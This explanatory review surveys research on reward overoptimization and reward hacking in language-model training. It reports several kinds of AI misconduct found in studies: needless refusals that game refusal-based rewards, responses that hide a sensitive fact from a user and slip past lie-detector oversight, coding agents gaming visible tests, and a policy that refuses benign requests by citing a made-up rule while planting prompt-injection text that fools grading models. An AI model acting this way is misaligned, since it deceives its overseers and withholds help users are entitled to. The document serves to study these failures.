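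The square root comes from assuming that rewards are normally distributed. If they had an exponential upper tail instead, the best of m answers would exceed the average by roughly log m, and the data limit would grow like log M. Aouad and colleagues checked the gold scores for four prompts and found that none were normally distributed; all four distributions had their longer tail on the low side. The formula therefore seems to tolerate some departure from the assumption.

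The KL bound would fail if rewards were heavy-tailed, for the same reason Kwa and colleagues give for heavy-tailed errors. A policy that gives an answer scoring t with probability c/t raises its average reward by about c for any large t, and the KL divergence this requires shrinks toward zero as t grows.

The model allows for random labeling errors, which lower the guaranteed gain but not the ceiling. But it measures a dataset by its number of comparisons, and two datasets of the same size can contain very different amounts of information. In one experiment in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), 2,048 comparisons that each included the best of 16 answers produced a reward model as accurate as one trained on 8,192 comparisons that each used only two answers. This is consistent with the ceiling, which assumes that nobody uses the rewards to choose the pairs.

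What a reward model can learn from comparisons also depends on how carefully raters read the answers. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are about equally good from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. If raters skim the mistaken fund advice and split evenly between it and the correct reply, the Bradley–Terry formula treats the two as equally good. In Xing's model, the number of labels needed to identify the better answer is proportional to 1/(β²Δ²), where Δ is the true difference in quality and β is how strongly raters' choices respond to it. Halving β quadruples the number of labels needed, and at β = 0 no number is enough.

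When raters notice flaws more easily in some comparisons than in others, the fitted ranking can be wrong even if the majority is right about every pair. Suppose 100 raters compare each pair among three answers. A beats B by 55 to 45 and beats C by 55 to 45, while B beats C by 80 to 20 because C's flaw is obvious next to B. With equal numbers of comparisons, Bradley–Terry scores follow total wins, so B ranks first with 125 and A second with 110, and adding more raters would make this wrong order more certain.

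Better labeling can help. Liu and colleagues' reward model gained 0.4 points on the benchmark average when annotators vetted new comparisons just by reading them, and 3.2 points when they followed a detailed protocol and could use search engines and other tools. Adding 12 million unvetted comparisons did not improve the initial model.

Comparisons also don't record how much better one answer is than another. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, prove that this missing information can leave a policy far from optimal even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. This can happen when a policy must use one strategy for many prompts it cannot tell apart. A strategy that wins narrowly on most of them and fails badly on the rest can rank above one that is reliably good.

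A similar loss occurs when raters disagree. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which most users slightly prefer one option and a minority strongly dislikes it. If 70% favour it by 1 point and 30% oppose it by 10, users are on average 2.3 points worse off with it, yet it wins about 51% of noisy comparisons and gets the higher Bradley–Terry score. The data law assumes a single gold reward behind all the labels, so it excludes such disagreements and any systematic errors that raters share.

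## Larger policies trained against an imperfect reward

A more capable policy may find flaws in a reward model that a weaker one misses, but it is also better at the task, so it can often score well without exploiting them. Researchers can test which effect is stronger by keeping the reward model fixed and varying the policy's size. Gao and colleagues tried two sizes and saw almost no difference in overoptimization. Later studies covered wider ranges, and larger policies overoptimized more in some and less in others. The next section discusses one of these studies, on creative writing.

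### Hand-written rewards and sudden failures

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulations: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, and the Atari game Riverraid. The agents were small neural networks and the rewards were formulas, so the study did not test language models or learned reward models. For each simulation, the researchers wrote a true reward and one or more flawed proxies, for a total of nine proxies. They trained agents on a proxy, scored them on both the proxy and the true reward, and varied network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

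Five of the nine proxies led to low true reward. With these five, larger networks tended to get more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of the five, the agents' behavior changed abruptly at a certain network size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

In one traffic simulation, for example, an agent controls cars joining a highway. The true goal is a short average commute, but the proxy reward is the average speed of all the cars. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the car merges, everyone slows to 20 meters per second. If it stops on the ramp, the others drive at 22, and the average over all 21 cars is about 20.95. Stopping therefore earns more proxy reward, even though the stopped car never arrives. Smaller networks learned to merge, while larger ones learned to stop. A developer who tested only the smaller networks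 and extended the trend would have had little warning of this change.

More capacity did no harm with the other four proxies. In Riverraid, for example, one proxy rewarded a pilot for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so they also scored more points. In the insulin case, the proxy was the patient's medical risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin, which counts as a failure only for a patient who puts cost first.

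Pan and colleagues found that proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most of the cases they examined, including cases with reward hacking, which suggests that the harmful proxies were not simply bad measures. But the correlation only describes behavior a policy already shows, and a more capable policy may discover behavior outside that range. Kinds of capability other than size also mattered. When the researchers let a traffic agent control its acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell.

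### Training without a separate reward model

Two years later, an experiment with language models gave the opposite result. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train a policy directly on comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It starts from the usual goal of maximizing the score minus τ times the KL divergence. The ideal policy for that goal multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is the answer's score. Solving for the score gives

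r = τ × log(new probability / starting probability) + constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. DPO can therefore adjust the policy's probabilities until they predict the raters' choices, and the policy acts as its own reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters from the openly available Pythia family on about 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They tried three training objectives and seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of new posts with human-written ones.

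Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved away from their starting point. The 1-billion-parameter model performed poorly and began to overoptimize almost immediately. It also moved much further from its starting point at the same penalty strength. The 6.9-billion-parameter model did better, and it showed little or no overoptimization under one objective, which aims for a fixed gap between the two answers instead of an ever larger one.

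Smaller models also relied more on summary length, which explained more of the variation in their implied scores. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that models with limited capacity fall back on simple features. But length can't fully explain the overoptimization, because correcting for length did not stop it.

Another cause may be that comparisons provide no information about answers outside the dataset. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and raters split evenly between them. A policy that gives each answer 50% of the time fits these labels perfectly, but so does one that gives each 1% of the time and a third answer, which no rater saw, the other 98%.

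The experiment doesn't show what a larger policy would do with an unchanged reward. The policy and the reward model are the same network, so enlarging one enlarges the other, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model may have done better only because it was a better reward model.

### Language models and fixed scorers

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained policies with about 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters against a fixed reward model and found that larger policies improved less. This fits the pattern from 2022, when the larger policy started with better answers and had less to gain. Their benchmarks measure overall performance, so we can't tell from them whether the larger policies exploited the reward model more or less.

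*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct measurement. In rubric-based training, a judge checks each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward is the weighted share it marks as met. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge. Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then checked the same answers. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the weak judge had newly marked as met and calculated what share all three stronger judges rejected.

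This share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points at all three policy sizes. Using a stronger judge made a much larger difference than changing the policy size. When the 7-billion-parameter policy trained against GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21% with no upward trend. Because this is a share of new credit, policies with equal shares may still have different numbers of falsely credited answers.

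Even the stronger judge could not penalize faults that the rubric left out. After the policy was trained against this judge, the three reference models rated its answers better than the untrained policy's on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but rated the untrained policy's answers better on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and the trained policy became more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. The traffic formula had a similar gap because it gave too little weight to the car stuck on the ramp.

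### Image questions at four sizes

Yao, Wang and colleagues (July 2026) varied both the policy and the reward in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. In their main task, the policy receives an image and a question, and should answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. The policies were Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters.

The simplest of the three main reward designs, called outcome-only, checks whether the reply contains a refusal phrase. Refusing a risky request earns 3 points and answering it costs 3. Answering a harmless question earns 1.5 points and refusing it costs 1.5. If the policy's estimate of the probability that a request is risky is p, refusing beats answering by

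6p − 3(1 − p) = 9p − 3

Refusing therefore gives a higher expected reward whenever p is above one third. A policy will refuse many harmless questions if it often cannot tell the two kinds of request apart, and has less incentive to do so if it can.

The answer-aware design reduces the rewards and penalties for refusing and adds up to 3 points for using the same words as a reference answer. The evidence-aware design also uses keyword matching to give credit for mentioning things that appear in the image.

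A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged the replies to 320 test questions. The hacking rate is the share of all replies that the judge classified as reward hacking, such as needless refusals, stock phrases and generic answers that ignored the question. The worse rate is the share of replies that the judge scored lower than the same policy's reply before reinforcement learning.

| Policy parameters | Hacking rate, outcome-only | Hacking rate, answer-aware | Hacking rate, evidence-aware | Worse rate, answer-aware |
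|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% | 40.0% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% | 35.3% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 41.7% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% | 26.4% |

At 32 billion parameters, the worse rate with the outcome-only reward was still 54.9%. Switching to the answer-aware reward lowered it to 26.4% and lowered the hacking rate from 18.3% to 11.9%, the figure in the table. The hacking rate and the worse rate are not directly comparable.

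Yao and colleagues conclude that size and reward design each help but that neither is enough. The smallest policy with the simplest reward has a hacking rate of 42.6%. A better reward alone lowers this to 25.5%, a larger policy alone to 18.3%, and both together to 11.9%. Under the outcome-only reward, nearly all the benefit of size appears by 8 billion parameters. The further drop at 32 billion is smaller than the sampling error of about two percentage points for 320 questions. Under the answer-aware reward, the worse rate shows no steady trend with size, although it is lowest for the largest policy.

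The reward formula may explain why a 32-billion-parameter policy could get worse on over half the questions. All three designs subtract 0.01 points per word and add 0.1 for replies longer than five words. Under the outcome-only reward, a helpful 100-word answer to a harmless question earns 0.6 points, while an uninformative six-word reply earns 1.54. Better judgment about which requests are risky does not remove this incentive to write less. The answer-aware reward offsets it, because a reply that uses about half the words in the reference answer gains roughly 2.1 points.

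The evidence-aware reward did slightly worse than the answer-aware one at every size, even though it used more information. A policy could collect the extra credit by naming objects without using them to answer the question. In a separate chart task, the researchers had a strong vision model check the evidence instead, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They attribute the difference to the more reliable checker, which is plausible, but the task also changed.

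A stress test in the same study used an extreme reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and far less for anything else. With the reinforcement learning algorithm RLOO, the worse rate on harmless questions rose from 79.5% at 2 billion parameters to 86.1% at 8 billion. With DAPO, another such algorithm, it fell from 78.2% to 73.9%. The effect of policy size can therefore reverse depending on the training algorithm, even with the same reward.

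### Undetected deception from 1 to 405 billion parameters

The studies discussed so far count failures that a stronger model can detect. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) is among the few to measure how often failures get past a checker as models grow. The checker is a lie detector, a simple classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to estimate whether its response is deceptive.

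In the training scenarios, an AI assistant knows a sensitive fact relevant to a user's question. In one, an activist asks how preparations for a protest are going, and the assistant knows that the activist's personal data has leaked to the company they are protesting. A response that leaves out the fact counts as deceptive, even if everything in it is true.

Hollinsworth and colleagues simulated two kinds of labeler, a cheap one who fell for plausible lies and an expensive one who did not. The expensive labeler scored any response that a lie detector flagged. Each comparison paired a truthful response with a deceptive one. The labelers preferred the deceptive response 73% of the time when the detector missed it, but only 12% of the time when the detector flagged it. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and then trained a policy against it.

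The detector's true positive rate is the share of lies it flags. At 99%, only one lie in a hundred reaches the cheap labeler, so the reward model is trained on very few examples of lies that score well. It gets many more such examples at 60%, when forty lies in a hundred get through.

With a lie detector that had a 99% true positive rate, undetected deception fell from 34% of responses for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. Like the undetected error rate, this measure is a share of all responses, but the lie detector replaces the human evaluator. The trend was robust only at true positive rates of 80% and above. At lower rates it was barely significant and depended on a single training run of the largest model. Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters showed a similar but noisier trend, which was clear at 90% and 99% but not statistically significant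 at 70% or below.

GPT-4o classified responses as deceptive or not, and its labels matched human labels 86% of the time, so the exact deception rate of 14% is uncertain. The downward trend is more reliable, unless larger models' lies are also harder for GPT-4o to recognize. In that case, part of the decline would come from GPT-4o missing more lies.

The policy, the reward model and the detector all grew together, so the decline could have several causes. At true positive rates of 80% and below, larger reward models learned the cheap labeler's preference for undetected lies more accurately, which should have increased deception. Deception still fell with scale because larger policies were less deceptive before reinforcement learning began. In a statistical analysis, the starting policy's deception and the reward model's preference for lies had effects of similar size on the final result in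 most experiments, though Hollinsworth and colleagues caution that this analysis can't prove causation.

A high true positive rate can also come with many false alarms. When the researchers trained the detector on a different dataset from the one used to train the policy, undetected deception stayed about as low at high true positive rates. But for Qwen models in this setup, a detector that caught 90% of lies also flagged more than 30% of truthful responses. The researchers kept every policy fairly close to its starting point, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. They acknowledge that very aggressive training may go further, and the trend could look different if it does.

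### Why the studies disagree

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) collects findings on how different risks change with model size and notes that most comparisons cover only two to five sizes within one model family. Some findings show reward hacking increasing with size, while others show it decreasing. Several differences between the experiments help explain the disagreement.

The most important factor may be how much skill an exploit takes. Only larger networks found the strategy of stopping the car on the ramp. A stock refusal is easier to produce than a good answer about an image, so a policy too weak to do the task well can end up refusing instead. If this explanation is right, larger policies should drop crude exploits and learn ones that take more skill. The overall hacking rate could then fall while the remaining exploits become more sophisticated. None of these studies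 sorted exploits by difficulty across policy sizes, so the explanation is untested.

Failure rates can also fall only because models become more skilled. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming projects, with visible tests for individual features and hidden tests that combined them. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models failed fewer hidden tests, though none completely closed the gap between visible and hidden pass rates. *SpecBench* treats this gap as a measure of reward hacking. But a model can also fail hidden tests because it lacks the skill to make the features work together, so the gap would shrink with capability even if stronger models exploited visible tests just as readily.

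A model can also become more capable without getting larger. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models and found that reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate at which they exploited flaws in a task's specification by 32% to 170%. Such training improves problem solving, but it may also teach a model to look for whatever passes a check, which a larger pretrained model has not necessarily practiced.

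The experiments also differ in how strongly the policies were optimized. Yao and colleagues used the same KL penalty strength for every policy size. Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that the same strength produces different KL divergences at different sizes, so they adjusted it during training to keep the divergence constant. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiment, the smallest model moved furthest from its initial policy. If the same happened with the image questions, some of the small policies' extra hacking came from moving further rather than from lower capability.

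Finally, a policy's error rate may be low after training because it was low before training. Suppose training raises a small policy's undetected errors from 30% to 35% of answers and a large policy's from 10% to 18%. The large policy is still safer to use, but training raised its error rate by more, which a comparison of the final rates alone would miss.

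## Larger judges for creative writing: better scores and repeated openings

A checker can identify a needless refusal or a concealed fact, but a developer who wants better short stories has to rely on somebody's taste. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) varied the sizes of both the judge and the policy for story writing. Policies trained with larger judges wrote stories that a fixed reference judge rated more highly. But no person read the stories to confirm the improvement, and in one setting nearly all the top-rated stories began with the same line.

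### From Reddit votes to a reference judge

The training data comes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post short fiction in response to prompts and readers vote on the stories. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, turned these votes into pairs of stories on the same prompt. They kept stories with at least 10 upvotes and dropped pairs with a vote gap below 25%. The winner also had to be posted later, so that it could not have won just by being online longer. In 65% of the remaining pairs the winner was the longer story, so they removed pairs until length favored neither side. A reward model trained without this last step usually preferred the longer story.

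Votes are still weaker evidence than direct comparisons. A voter need not have read both stories, and people also upvote for social reasons.

Raychev and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 of these pairs. This reference judge matched the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. The researchers then used it to label about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories, and trained smaller Qwen3 judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the labeled pairs.

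Each judge has two versions. The answer-only version outputs A or B and was trained to imitate the reference judge's verdicts. The reasoning version writes out its reasoning first and was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for matching the reference judge's verdict. The two versions therefore differ in training method as well as format.

The researchers trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters using online DPO, which collects new comparisons throughout training. The current policy wrote two stories for a prompt, and the judge's choice between them became the next comparison. The judge evaluated each pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded the pair if the two verdicts canceled out.

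They saved sample stories every 10 training steps, for about 460 steps, and rated them using the reference judge's pairwise verdicts. The ratings use the Elo scale, which is the Bradley–Terry formula scaled so that a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a comparison, or a 91% win rate. A 100-point lead means a 64% win rate. Ratings from different judges, or from different sets of competing policies, are not comparable.

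### Gains from larger judges

With a 4-billion-parameter policy and answer-only judges, the average of each run's five highest ratings was 1467 for the 4-billion-parameter judge, 1513 for 8 billion and 1630 for 14 billion. Ratings therefore still improved when the judge was more than three times the policy's size. The 163-point gap means that the reference judge would prefer stories from the policy trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge over those from the policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter one about 72% of the time. Reasoning judges also improved with size, but less steadily, with the 8-billion-parameter one reaching 1488 and the 14-billion-parameter one 1437.

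A formula fitted to all the configurations gives a gain of about 136 points for each doubling of an answer-only judge's size and 116 for each doubling of a reasoning judge's. The gains were smaller once the judge was larger than the policy. Going from 4 to 14 billion parameters, or 1.8 doublings, added 163 points, which is about 90 per doubling. The 136-point figure may not predict the gain from the next doubling, because the formula has six coefficients fitted to only 16 configurations, with one training run each, and the reference judge both selected the five best checkpoints and rated them.

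It is also unclear whether larger judges removed the eventual decline or only delayed it. The six highest-rated configurations all peaked between steps 420 and 460, close to the end of the recorded runs. In a separate set of runs with an answer-only judge, weakening the KL penalty from τ = 0.1 to τ = 0.002 raised the peak rating from under 400 to over 1,100, so these policies could apparently move further before their reference ratings fell.

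One run with a reasoning judge did show clear overoptimization. The policy and the judge both had 4 billion parameters. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from the training judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its rating from the reference judge fell from 803 to 501. These ratings imply that the training judge would pick the later stories over the earlier ones 72% of the time, while the reference judge would pick them only 15% of the time.

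Larger policies reached this point sooner. Under a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy near step 320, while the two smaller policies peaked near the end. Gao and colleagues had found that policies of two sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Both results may hold, because a larger policy could move further with each step, but the surviving KL records from these runs are too heavily processed to check this. Policy size can't be the whole explanation, because the 8-billion-parameter policy did not peak until step 450 under an answer-only judge that also had 4 billion parameters.

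### More accurate judges and worse policies

At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge on fixed pairs of human-written stories more often than the answer-only judges did. But models trained with the answer-only judges usually got higher ratings from the reference judge. The table gives their lead, again averaged over each run's five best checkpoints.

| Policy parameters | Judge parameters | Answer-only lead | 95% interval |
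|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −19 | −59 to 25 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 94 | 48 to 134 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 24 | −2 to 65 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 159 | 133 to 214 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 141 | 93 to 189 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 25 | −18 to 88 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 193 | 134 to 257 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 243 | 189 to 343 |

Answer-only judges did better than reasoning judges in seven of the eight settings, and in five of those the interval for the difference is entirely above zero. The intervals come from resampling the recorded comparisons, so they don't include variation between training runs. Policies trained with answer-only judges also kept more of their gains. They lost an average of 60 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 130 for policies trained with reasoning judges.

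The same thing happened within the training of a single judge. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several stages and trained a policy with each version. The judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but training with the 250-step version produced the better policy.

We can't tell from these runs whether the reasoning itself or the way the judges learned to reason is responsible. The training method clearly matters for accuracy. When Fein and colleagues trained judges to imitate reasoning written by GPT-4.1, accuracy fell from 78% to 72%. In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, a 4-billion-parameter judge reached only 64.7% by imitating a larger model's reasoning, but 83.2% with reinforcement learning. Because reinforcement learning rewarded only the verdict, the judge may have learned reasoning that leads to the right verdicts on Reddit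 stories but fails on the policy's own stories. The researchers raise this hypothesis but did not test it.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found some support for this idea outside fiction. It compared two reasoning judges, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter policy improved when trained with the smaller judge but collapsed when trained with the larger one. On one benchmark, 59% of the larger judge's correct verdicts rested on reasons that did not match a reference explanation, compared with 40% for the smaller judge. For example, a judge may correctly choose a comforting reply over a clinical one but cite the comforting reply's bullet points as the reason. A policy can then earn reward by adding bullet points.

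Lai and colleagues also trained the 14-billion-parameter judge further, rewarding it only for correct verdicts. Its accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, and the share of correct verdicts with mismatched reasons rose from 40% to 47%. A policy trained with this judge was still about as good as one trained with the original, so worse reasons do not always visibly harm the policy.

### What fixed test pairs miss

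Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes affect training more than others. If a judge picks the wrong story in a pair, the DPO update pushes the policy toward the worse story, by an amount that varies from pair to pair. As with raters' errors, mistakes that all favor one feature, such as a stock phrase, do more damage than scattered ones. A judge that is right 82% of the time can therefore do more harm than one that is right 79% of the time.

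Some mistakes even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyzed policy gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning algorithms that most language model training uses. In their simplest model, the internal score that determines an answer's probability grows at a rate of

probability of the answer × (its reward − average reward)

Suppose an excellent answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The excellent answer's score therefore grows at 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016, while the mediocre answer's score grows at 0.2 × 1.42, or about 0.28. Because the mediocre answer gains about 17 times as fast, the policy can get stuck on it for a very long time. A judge that wrongly gave the mediocre answer the lowest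 reward would steer the policy toward the excellent one.

DPO works differently, so this calculation doesn't directly explain the results for stories. But Shang and colleagues also trained language models with 13 reward models and found that the reward models' accuracy correlated only weakly with how much the language models improved. The correlation stayed below 0.4 even for versions of accuracy they designed to ignore harmless mistakes, and in some settings it was negative.

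The choice of test pairs also matters. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, and used each in turn as the ground truth. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, the most informative test pairs compared middling answers with poor ones. For reinforcement learning, they compared the best answers with middling ones, probably because a heavily trained policy seldom writes poor answers, so the reward model has to choose among good ones.

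*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 test designs for 14 reward models in mathematics, where correct answers are known. One design paired a human-written solution with a wrong one from GPT-4, and its results explained only about 3% of the variation in how badly a policy overoptimized. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens (word fragments) and step-by-step machine solutions averaged 407, so a reward model could do well on this test by recognizing style. Another design compared three correct and three incorrect solutions from a variety of models, and its results explained 94% of the variation. However, the designs that best predicted overoptimization under best-of-n were not the best at predicting the results of reinforcement learning.

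In the creative-writing tests, humans wrote both stories in each pair, so judges can't tell the stories apart by whether a human or a machine wrote them. But when the judges are used to train a policy, they compare only machine-written stories. A judge's size may matter more in training than its test accuracy suggests. Fein and colleagues found no significant accuracy gain from enlarging answer-only judges beyond 1 or 1.5 billion parameters, whereas the policies Raychev and colleagues trained kept improving with judges of up to 14 billion.

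### One opening line and a second judge

Raychev and colleagues examined the top-rated stories from two of their settings. In one setting, the policy and an answer-only judge had 4 billion parameters each, and 94% of the stories opened with the same line even though they answered different prompts. Stories from the matching run with a reasoning judge repeated fewer lines, but their style had also converged.

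A judge that compares two stories on one prompt has little chance of catching repeated openings. Once the policy starts nearly every story with the same line, both stories contain it, so the line can't decide which story wins and training doesn't discourage it. Someone who asks for a single story won't notice the repetition either, and may think the opening is good, but someone who reads ten will notice it at once. Neither the judge's score nor the reference rating measures repetition across stories.

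The researchers then had another judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, compare the top-rated stories from answer-only and reasoning runs. Its instructions covered originality, coherence and writing quality. It chose the answer-only story for 17 of 40 prompts when the training judges had 4 billion parameters, and for 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion. The total, 42 of 80, is close to chance.

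The reference judge's ratings imply a much larger advantage. At their peaks, the answer-only policies led by 135 points in the smaller setting and 269 in the larger one, equivalent to about 27 and 33 wins out of 40, or 60 out of 80 combined. These leads are uncertain, and picking each run's highest rating tends to exaggerate them. The second judge also belongs to the same model family and judged each pair only once. Answer-only judges may still have a small true advantage, but the check gives little support for one as large as the ratings imply.

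### Better stories or a shared taste

The reference judge and the answer-only judges are all Qwen3 models that output a bare verdict, and the smaller ones learned from the reference judge's labels. If they share a taste that readers lack, a policy can raise its reference rating by catering to that taste. Suppose the reference score is the sum of how much readers like a story and how well it fits the shared taste. With invented numbers:

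| Training judge | Readers' liking | Fit to shared taste | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Large, better stories | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Large, stronger shared taste | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The reference score rises by the same amount with either large judge, but in the last row readers like the stories less than before, which would be displacement. The doubt is greatest for the largest judges, as it was for Gao and colleagues' largest proxies.

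The 79% agreement with Reddit votes offers limited reassurance, since it too was measured on human-written stories. Fein and colleagues tested how well a reward model trained on the Reddit pairs judges machine-written stories. They generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and used the 8-billion-parameter reward model to select the best and worst. Crowd workers preferred the story the model rated best 57% of the time and the one it rated worst 41% of the time. The same model had matched the Reddit votes on 78% of human-written pairs.

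Part of that drop probably reflects disagreement among individual readers, which vote totals average out. But the best and worst of 64 stories should be fairly easy to tell apart, and the reward model's preference matched readers' choices only modestly more often than chance. The result suggests that larger judges could well have produced some real improvement, but it doesn't show how much of a 163-point lead readers would notice. It also comes from a different reward model, and the stories weren't written by a policy trained against a judge.

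Raychev and colleagues suspect that fine-tuned judges revert to the preferences of the original Qwen3 models when stories are unlike the judges' training data. They propose comparing the reference judge with the 32-billion-parameter model they built it from, on human stories and on stories from early and late in training. If the two agreed more as training went on, the judge would be losing what it had learned from the votes. Readers might still like the late stories, so the comparison would also need human ratings.

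## Reasoning judges: outputs that deceive the reference judge

Without reading a policy's answers, we can't tell whether a high rating from a reference judge means that the answers are good or that the judge is wrong. In an experiment published in March 2026, researchers at Meta and Yale trained policies against judges of several sizes, some of which reasoned before scoring. They had a much stronger model grade the answers, and they also read the answers themselves. Some of the highest grades went to a policy that had learned to fool the grader.

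### The judges and the policies

The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an openly available reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers used its judgments to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters as smaller judges, much as Gao and colleagues had used their gold model.

Non-reasoning judges learned to output a score immediately. Reasoning judges, which had up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the reasoning that gpt-oss-120b writes before it gives a score, a step called distillation. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for agreeing with gpt-oss-120b's scores.

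The researchers trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, for up to 1,200 steps. As a defense against manipulation, the judges already had instructions to check whether an answer was crafted to get a high score and, if so, to treat it as very poor.

### Larger non-reasoning judges delay the fall

With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained against. Their scores from the reference judge rose for a while and then fell. As with reward models in 2022, larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but did not prevent it. Even with the 14-billion-parameter judge, every policy showed severe reward hacking by the end of training, and the researchers report no sign that the eventual failure was milder.

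A KL penalty did not help either. The researchers trained the Llama policy against the 14-billion-parameter judge with four penalty strengths, the largest 100 times the smallest, and saw similar reward hacking each time.

### Reasoning judges appear to solve the problem

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference judge's scores kept rising. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge thus achieved what a non-reasoning judge more than three times its size could not. (Raychev and colleagues found the opposite ranking in fiction, where answer-only judges usually trained the better policies.)

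The improvement was slow for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which the researchers took as a sign that the policies had found an effective strategy. Someone who stopped at step 600 would have seen only modest progress and had no reason to expect the faster improvement.

Size still mattered among the reasoning judges. With the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, reference scores peaked higher and reward hacking was less severe than with its non-reasoning counterpart, but the scores still declined. From these scores alone, a researcher would conclude that a large enough reasoning judge removes overoptimization.

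### How the policy earned its scores

The researchers inspected 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found the same strategy throughout, a needless refusal combined with prompt injection (text planted in an answer to change how another model interprets its task). In one example, a user asks for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The policy refuses, citing a rule that doesn't exist, and then adds text meant for the judge, presenting the refusal as correct and praising it.

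The reference judge gave this output a 9. In its written reasoning, it accepted the invented rule, called the refusal correct and stated that there was no adversarial content. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-120b with prompt injection in mind. The researchers also rewrote the judge's instructions several times and added warnings about this specific pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it.

### A second judge is fooled too

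The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard is a benchmark in which a strong language model, in this case GPT-4.1, compares a system's answers with those of a fixed baseline system. On the 250 creative-writing prompts, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, against 92.4% for OpenAI's o3 and 89.2% for DeepSeek-R1, both far stronger models. On the 500 harder prompts, mostly about software and mathematics, it scored only 39.1%.

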